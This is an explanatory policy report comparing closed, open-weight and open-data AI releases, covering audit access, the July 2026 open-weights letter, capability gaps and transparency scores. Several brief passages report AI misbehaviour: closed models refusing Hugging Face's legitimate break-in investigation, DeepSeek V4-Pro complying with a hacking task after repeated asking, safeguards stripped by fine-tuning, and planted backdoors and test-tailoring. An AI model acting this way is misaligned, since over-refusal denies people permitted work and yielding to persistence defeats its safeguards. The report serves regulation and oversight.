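# Open-weight, open-data and closed AI models: what regulators can see and verify

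## Closed, open-weight and open-data releases, and what a regulator needs to check

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) set during training. The developer's code gives the program a stretch of text, compares its prediction with what actually followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The most capable models, called frontier models, now write software, answer medical questions and act for their users with little supervision. Governments have begun to regulate them, but how much a government can find out about a model depends largely on what the developer has chosen to publish.

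### The parts of a model, and who gets to see them

Besides the final weights, four things matter to an outsider. The training data is the text, and often the images or audio, that the model learned from. The training code includes the programs that cleaned and filtered the data and ran the training. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. Documentation ranges from a short summary to a long technical report with test results. *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reproduces the Linux Foundation's finer breakdown into 17 components.

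Developers share or withhold these parts in three main ways. In a closed release, the public can use the model only through the developer's app or programming interface, and the weights, data and code stay private. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, but the developer withholds the training data and most of the training code. In an open-data release, the developer publishes the weights, data and code, so outsiders can examine how it made the model. The table below builds on a comparison by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its examples of each kind of release come from *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026).

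| Part | Closed | Open-weight | Open-data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Private | Public | Public |
| Training data | Private | Private, sometimes with a partial description | Public |
| Training code | Private | Mostly private | Public |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Private | Usually private | Sometimes public |
| Documentation | At the developer's discretion | At the developer's discretion | Includes the data sources and the training recipe |
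| Current example | Claude Opus (Anthropic) | Kimi (Moonshot AI) | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

Some releases do not fit the columns. For instance, a developer can publish its training code but withhold the weights, which helps only those who can afford to train the model again. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, therefore want policymakers to rate each component separately instead of using a single scale from closed to open. That is sound advice for drafting a law, but publishing the weights still has the largest consequences because a developer cannot undo it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that people can copy published weights indefinitely and retrain them cheaply to remove the built-in safeguards.

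### Why most downloadable models are not open source

Developers often call a downloadable model "open source", a term from software, where it refers to the instructions that programmers write and read. The OECD notes that weights are the product of a training process rather than instructions of this kind. Someone who has only the weights cannot see how training produced them.

The Open Source Initiative has drawn up a separate Open Source AI Definition for this reason. Under version 1.0, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Those freedoms mean little without the materials that a developer would itself use to change the model, so the developer must also provide:

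- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code that it used to process the data and to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Intermediate checkpoints appear in the definition only as an example of what a developer might include.

A model can count as open-source AI without being an open-data release. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must share any training data it may legally pass on, and say where others can get data that is publicly viewable or for sale. For data it cannot share, such as personal medical records, a detailed description is enough. Critics want all training data released without exception. The organisation replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny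 niche and rule it out in fields like medicine. That reply is reasonable from a hospital's point of view, but a regulator would have to take the description on trust because no outsider may see the data.

Most downloadable models fail the definition because the developer has withheld required parts (usually the data information and the training code), the licence forbids certain uses, or both. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, also list IBM's Granite and "many other commercially-produced systems" as failures. These models are old, but the pattern has continued. Donaghy and colleagues describe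 the data and methods behind Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, the leading Chinese open-weight families, as opaque to varying degrees. The Open Source Initiative does not certify individual models, so a regulator has no official list to consult when a company claims the label.

### How secrecy became normal

AI researchers used to publish their trained models routinely. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead, then one with 345 million parameters in May, and shared the larger versions with selected partners. In *Some thoughts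 on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) called the decision unusual and reported a largely negative reaction among academics, some of whom suspected a bid for media attention. OpenAI described the process as an experiment in staged release that would end with publication, and by August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months.

Four years later OpenAI had no such plan. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason and that safety would become an important one as models grew more capable. This order matters for regulation because a company that fears its rivals has a reason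 to keep details from the public, but a much weaker one to keep them from an authority that is bound to secrecy. OpenAI said in the report that it would share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the value of transparency.

Meanwhile other companies were publishing weights, including Meta with its Llama models and later the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. By the OECD's count, open-weight models made up about 55% of the models that cloud providers offered commercially by April 2025, though this figure doesn't measure how much each model was used. After DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best closed systems, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman conceded that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted by Nobel and colleagues). In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of a family of models named gpt-oss, which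 a blog post about the OECD's primer *AI openness* describes as a significant shift for the company. The weights were the only one of the three things OpenAI had withheld in 2019 that it now released, and the training data stayed private.

### Disclosure and verification

People who call for transparency in AI may want public disclosure, confidential disclosure or verification. Public disclosure means the developer tells everyone something about its model or practices. Confidential disclosure means it tells an authority, which keeps the information private. Verification is a check that someone other than the developer can carry out without relying on the developer's word. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public, measures only public disclosure.

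Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, in 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Members of the public cannot verify any of the card's results on dangerous capabilities because they can test only the commercial version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commercial model's safeguards can hide its full capabilities, and that query limits can keep testers from reaching statistically meaningful results. Anthropic gave two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, less than a week to test the model before release.

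Meta did the opposite in the same year, publishing the weights of its Llama 4 models but, as Özcan and colleagues observed, no assessment of them against its own safety framework. The public learned almost nothing about Meta's tests, but anyone with suitable hardware could download the models and run new tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the news site Transformer, makes a similar complaint about DeepSeek and Alibaba and concludes that outsiders can only take the companies' word that their releases were safe. This is right about the companies' own evaluations but too pessimistic about the models, which outsiders can test for themselves.

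Published weights help attackers as well as examiners, and companies have legitimate secrets, so a regulator's need to check a model does not by itself justify requiring publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as auditors already do with company accounts for investors. It grades such audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor still depends heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a good audit of a closed developer still requires considerable trust in the company.

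### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor's findings also depend on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and internal computations, and can retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. For example, an auditor might see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and deployed the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

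*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper argues that such testing works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues explain why it is not enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss a failure that occurs only on rare ones. They also cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

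White-box access lets auditors use stronger methods. They can calculate gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, and use them to guide an automated search for inputs that break the safeguards. They can trace which internal computations produce a given behaviour. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability.

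A developer that publishes weights gives everyone white-box access. This doesn't include the training data, and Casper and colleagues list evaluating data among the things an auditor cannot do even with full white-box access. An open-data release also provides the training data. A closed release gives the public only black-box access, and anything deeper depends on an agreement with the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of closed models have mostly had black-box access too, often with little technical information that they could verify. The EU's code of practice for such models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose to fill this gap with three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They treat time separately, since a tester who has every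 kind of access but only four days to use it will still miss things.

### The six questions

A regulator needs to know the same six things about any model, whatever the form of its release.

1. What data did the developer train it on? The answer bears on copyright, privacy and bias, and on whether test questions slipped into the training data and inflated the scores. It bears on sabotage as well. A few poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, as Donaghy and colleagues warn. They add that even published data does not prove that the developer used that data and no other.

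2. How much computing power went into the training, and whose was it? Compute is a rough guide to capability, and the EU AI Act uses it to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. A common estimate for the main phase of training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the small pieces of text on which the model trained). Anyone who holds the weights can count the parameters. The number of tokens comes from the developer, or from published data and logs. The owner of the computers matters because a cloud company may hold records that do not depend on the developer's account.

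3. What can the model do at worst? The concern here is help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the costly error is the false negative, a dangerous ability that the tests fail to bring out. With an open-weight model the worst case includes whatever a hostile user could add by further training.

4. Do the safeguards work? A closed developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, all on its own servers and out of an outsider's sight. Safeguards trained into downloadable weights are open to anyone's inspection, and to anyone's removal. Users can even weaken them by accident, when they fine-tune a model for some harmless purpose.

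5. Is the model in use the one that the evaluators examined? Closed developers change their models, and the software around them, without a new release. An accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks", according to Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions fail. A downloaded file does not change, and two people can compare short digital fingerprints of their copies to confirm that they hold the same weights. But a business that builds a service on an open-weight model may have altered it first, and its customers cannot tell.

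6. What happened inside the developer? Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm before any customer sees it, for instance when the company uses it internally or when thieves steal it. They would have auditors look at information security, at internal use and at the way the company takes its safety decisions, with governance records and staff interviews as evidence. None of this is part of a model, so a developer can publish its weights, data and code in full and leave the question unanswered.

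## The July 2026 open-weights letter and the claim that openness and performance are compatible

In July 2026 much of the American technology industry asked its government not to restrict open-weight models. The companies argued that publishing weights makes AI safer, because more people can examine it, and that open models help the United States compete. Both arguments matter to a regulator that wants to check models for itself. Requiring openness would do little harm to a developer that can publish its weights and still compete, but it would seriously disadvantage one that can't.

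### How the letter came about

On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models. On 22 July, an association of 179 start-ups wrote to the White House to defend their access to foreign open-weight models, the newsletter *Cui Bono* reports.

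Two days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 companies and organisations. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend. The letter had 77 signatories by 28 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, and more than 270 within two weeks of its launch, according to *Cui Bono*. Amazon was missing at first but appears on the later list that Microsoft hosts. Anthropic is not on that list, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

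The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. They wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted measures, without restricting the technique itself.

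Many of the signatories stood to gain from open models. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the hardware that people run downloaded models on, and that the venture capital firms on the list fund start-ups that cannot afford the best closed models. The letter does not commit its signatories to publish anything, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep their best models closed.

### The transparency argument

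The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and modified copies are hard to trace. But the signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that when a society relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Open weights allow a large community of researchers to study a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories cite open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

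The letter is right that published weights let outsiders test a model. The comparison with software is weaker, because weights are not source code and repairs work differently. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers publish a fix and most users install it. A developer can publish a corrected model too, but an attacker who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) supports the letter's aim but thinks it stops short. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls publishing weights alone "open distribution", because outsiders still cannot see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. HAI's standard is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. That tier requires the code, the tooling, and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of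 it. With these, researchers could study how the data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, or audit how fairly it represents different groups.

Landay overstates this when he adds that without them outsiders can only observe a finished system and guess, since white-box access also lets outsiders trace its internal computations. But he has identified the main gap in the letter's argument, which is that weights alone do not let outsiders examine the training data.

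### Four versions of the compatibility claim

People who say that openness and performance are compatible may mean any of four things:

- an open model can perform near the frontier;
- a firm can publish its weights and stay in business;
- a country gains from open models;
- a developer can disclose more without performing worse.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Kimi K3's test scores, for example, are relevant to the first claim but don't show whether Moonshot can pay for its next model.

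### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Several organisations measure the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses this score to work out how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects these findings, along with a separate index for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs hacking tests, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The company Artificial Analysis averages several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index and tracks the gap in posts such as *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

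| Measurement | Date | Gap between the best open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| General capability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Hacking, AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
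| Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis | April 2026 | 6 points |
| Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis | June 2026 | 12 points behind the best available model |
| Intelligence Index, as ComplexDiscovery reports it | July 2026 | About 3 points |

The general lag is short, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of K3, illustrates how the lag is measured. It was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had scored 153.5, so the closed frontier had passed Kimi K2.6 at least five months before its release. The margins of error for the two scores overlap, so the average over many models is more reliable than any one pair.

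AISI's hacking result comes from two kinds of test. In the first, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises a data analyst might manage to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. In the second, the models attacked a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI places less weight on the network result because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also thinks its setup slightly understates what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

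Other government testers described similar results less favorably. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, yet "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. These findings are consistent with a lag of a few months, because the frontier can advance a lot in that time. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, both in closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

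Index points are harder to interpret than months. In April, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K2.6 at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. In June, on version 4.1 of its index, they scored 43 and 55. The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12, almost certainly because the tests had changed. Kimi K3's score of 57 in July, about three points behind the best closed model, was therefore a result on one index at one moment. By November the index had reached version 5.0, which Raschka (2026) describes as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. At the start of that month, only 15 of the 110 models in his gallery had a total score on the new version. One of them, Mistral Large 4, scored 26, which is not comparable with Kimi K3's 57 on an older version.

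Lower prices narrow the practical gap between open-weight and closed models. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, at $0.94 per task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Many buyers would accept a model that is four months behind at those prices. So the claim that an open model can perform near the frontier is true of open-weight models in general use, but less true of hacking, where regulators have most reason to care about the difference.

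### Whether open models depend on closed ones

Some of this performance may come from the closed models. Distillation needs far less computing power than training from scratch because the new model learns from a stronger model's answers. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, and Moonshot has denied distillation. If such accusations are right, open-weight models can stay close to the frontier only while other developers pay to train stronger models.

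The letter replies that distillation is a common technique in a long tradition of building on earlier work. That may answer the charge of wrongdoing, but it does not address the dependence. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute fit the suspicion without proving it. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, while GPT-5 scored 150 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly eleven times as many. Distillation could explain how Moonshot got a similar score with far less compute, but so could better training methods, since Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months later. Epoch also marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative. Published training data would help because outsiders could search it for text written by another model.

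### The gap for open-data models

Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM lead most of these comparisons, but none of them is an open-data release, so their scores are not evidence that an open-data model can compete.

The comparisons above do set a minimum for how far open-data models trail closed ones. An open-data model also has public weights, so it could in principle be the best downloadable model in any of them. The main candidates are OLMo, Apertus from Switzerland's public universities, and Nvidia's Nemotron, for the part of its data that Nvidia has published. None of these ranks first among downloadable models in any of the comparisons. The best open-data model must therefore be at least as far behind closed models as the best open-weight one, and is almost certainly further behind. Epoch and AISI treat downloadable models as one group, so their figures don't measure how much further.

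Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* is more useful because it scores the two kinds of openness separately. A model can earn up to 6 points for availability, which covers access to the weights and the licence terms, and up to 12 for transparency about its training methods, data and code. A developer that publishes only the weights, under a permissive licence, can get full marks for availability but very few for transparency. A policymaker who cites Kimi K3 as proof that openness is compatible with high performance is relying on its availability, which accounts for only 6 of the index's 18 points.

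### Publishing weights as a business

A company that gives away its weights has to earn money in other ways. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists hosting models, adapting them for customers and selling agents that carry out tasks inside a business. It cites Linux and Android as open systems that support very profitable products, but notes that investors value open-weight start-ups far below OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May, according to Axios.

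Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone else can host them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing alone. This is good for customers but bad for the developer, which also has to recover the cost of training. Moonshot has dealt with this problem by restricting commercial use of Kimi K3, the model that provides the strongest evidence that open weights can approach the frontier. ComplexDiscovery reports that, under the licence, companies earning large revenues from reselling the model as a service need a separate agreement.

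American companies have mostly kept their best models closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) observed that OpenAI and Meta were settling on the same policy of keeping their frontier models closed and releasing open models that were less capable. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss two days before it released GPT-5. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150, so this gap was largely OpenAI's choice. In April 2026, Meta, once the leading American champion of open weights, offered its Muse Spark model only as a service.

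The Manhattan Institute attributes part of the Chinese companies' strength to state subsidies, so they too are an imperfect test of the business model. Nvidia and Palantir profit from open weights chiefly by selling related hardware and services. A firm with another source of income can afford to publish weights, but no one has yet shown that a company can pay for frontier training, year after year, from open-weight models alone.

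### What a country gains

The case for a national benefit begins with adoption. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024, and by April 2026 models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of the text in a week. Their licences help, since 81% of the larger Chinese releases came with one of two standard permissive licences, compared with 29% of the larger American ones.

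These numbers measure popularity, but a country can benefit from popular open models without producing any itself. American start-ups save money by using Chinese models, which is why they wrote to the White House in July. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in that month, closed American models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the company finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Brookings adds that a model on local hardware responds faster and keeps working when a network fails, which matters in a vehicle or a rescue drone.

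A country cannot control how another country's models are made. The Manhattan Institute fears that Chinese models will carry political bias and hidden security flaws into American products. Brookings replies that people who want restrictions offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones, so Brookings is too dismissive. But open weights were not the cause, because OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model in the same study. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that countries gain from having good open models available and have some reason to want a domestic supply.

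### Disclosing more without performing worse

The claim that openness and performance are compatible is true in the narrowest sense, because publishing documentation about a finished model does not change its weights or lower its scores. Any harm to the developer comes later, if rivals copy the method or copyright holders find grounds to sue.

How much a disclosure helps competitors depends on what the developer reveals. Safety test results give a competitor little help, but the exact mixture of training data might save it months of experiments. AI Frontiers says there are few good objections to basic transparency, in which developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI and record their reasons for releasing the model. These steps don't require developers to publish their data or weights.

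Comparisons between open and closed models cannot settle whether openness and performance are compatible. If a non-profit publishes its data, its model may score lower than OpenAI's because the non-profit has less money and fewer chips, not because it publishes. A fair test would compare developers with similar resources, or one developer before and after it began to disclose more. Landay, at Stanford HAI, argues from history, noting that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from published research, as did most of the field's other major advances. This is good evidence that openness helps the field as a whole, but weaker evidence that it helps the company that publishes, because rivals may get most of the benefit.

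### Why publishing weights is irreversible

The most serious objection to open weights is that a developer cannot undo a mistaken release. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, AISI notes, its developer can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up those options permanently. Refusals trained into the model are often easy to remove. AISI's testers did not have to remove them from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused a hacking task at first but complied after they asked again a few times.

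Supporters of open weights have two good replies. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's experience in July supports them. AI Frontiers adds that the model is only one of several barriers to misuse. Banks can block payments, software companies can fix their products, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

The same article claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, but that claim is now out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, used published security fixes to work out how to attack Firefox. Browser developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. The model produced working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each.

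Whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders probably depends on the field. A software company can release a fix within days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a post on Anthropic's website that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute.

This is why AISI regards the lag between open and closed models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A regulator that wants to prevent harm from a particular set of weights has to act before anyone publishes them.

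### Mandatory testing instead of a ban

Amodei wrote that post on 27 July, after critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. He said the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. He proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and the model's tendency to act against its users' intentions.

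*Cui Bono* notes that these proposals suit Anthropic, since chip controls and a crackdown on distillation protect its investment in closed models. That is true, but a ban would have protected the company from competition more directly, as Amodei acknowledges. The signatories have interests too, so the motives on either side are a poor guide to who is right.

The important disagreement is over when a model's danger has to be proved. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. A regulator could reasonably wait for evidence of harm from a closed model, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Published weights can't be withdrawn once harm appears, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models. Even AI Frontiers, which defends open release at the frontier, would accept compulsory outside evaluations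 if they proved necessary.

Amodei concedes that the testing system would have to be global and include the Chinese government, since an American law cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

### Releasing weights in stages or on a schedule

A developer that does not want to publish its best model at once can start with a weaker version and watch how people use it before releasing more, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Published weights cannot be recalled, but a small model puts fewer capabilities permanently in public hands. For example, Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, has published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, which scores only 20 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. However, people using a small model can discover only some of a larger model's abilities,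 and the most dangerous ones may be missing from the small version altogether.

The Manhattan Institute wants open-weight releases to be predictable. American laboratories currently publish weights when it suits them, so businesses cannot plan around the next release. The leading laboratories withhold the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The same laboratories are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

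This is more attractive to regulators than a simple request for openness, because an outside body would examine each model before publication and everyone else could examine it afterwards. But the schedule would be hard to set. The institute wants models that are good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and it admits that there may be little room to meet all three demands. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. If that is right, an American laboratory would have to publish models less than about four months old to beat them. It would then be giving away something close to its best product, and the evaluators would have only weeks to decide whether it was safe.

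## The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index: how open-weight and closed developers compare

The signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that publishing weights makes AI more transparent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the best data on whether companies that publish weights also disclose more about everything else. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT use it to score developers of foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presented the third edition in December 2025. That edition was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered its results for Brazilian readers.

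### What earns a point

The index has 100 indicators, each scored one or zero. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model and how the developer monitors and restricts that use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as a sufficient answer, and an example.

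A developer earns the point for data acquisition methods, for instance, by saying which methods it used. The options include existing public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, text written by people and text generated by models. For other indicators, it must list the five largest sources of each kind. The team made many of the rules stricter in 2025. Previously, any clear description of several capabilities earned a point. A developer must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

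A developer can earn some points without disclosing the information they cover. For example, a developer that trains on rented computers may not know how much energy it used, but it still gets the point if it says so and names the company that holds the figure. It also generally gets the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. These rules are fair to the developer, but a regulator still doesn't learn how much energy was used.

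The team asked 23 companies to report on their own flagship models, and seven agreed, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. It wrote reports on six more companies from public documents, using an AI agent whose findings it checked by hand. The team did not score the other ten, which include Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which later backed the open-weights letter. The index also excludes non-profits and universities, so the organisations behind OLMo and Apertus, two of the main open-data models, are missing.

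Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The team then sent each company its provisional scores and gave it a week to respond, which often led to long exchanges. On average, companies clarified or updated 18.9 answers and gained almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. The final scores therefore partly reflect how much work a company was willing to do for the index.

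### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators were unchanged, and 55 were new. The list of companies also changed, and the two lowest scorers were newcomers. But seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years did worse, and several withheld facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped reporting the size of its training data and the amount of computing power it used. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

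Companies disclosed least about training data and compute, the first two of the six things a regulator needs to know. On average, they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their data and 26% of the points for compute. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, said how much compute their final training run took. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A regulator therefore cannot tell whether a model with a high score had already seen the answers.

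Companies disclosed less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk reports could help someone sue the developer.

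### How much of the open-weight lead comes from IBM

The five companies with open-weight flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones, overall and in each of the three domains. The table gives the totals from the paper and from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. Mistral counts as closed because its flagship, Medium 3, was closed, although it publishes the weights of other models.

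| Open-weight developer | Score | Closed developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Anthropic | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Google | 41 |
| Meta | 31 | Amazon | 39 |
| Alibaba | 26 | OpenAI | 35 |
| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |
| **Mean** | **50.0** | **Mean** | **34.9** |
| **Median** | **32** | **Median** | **37** |

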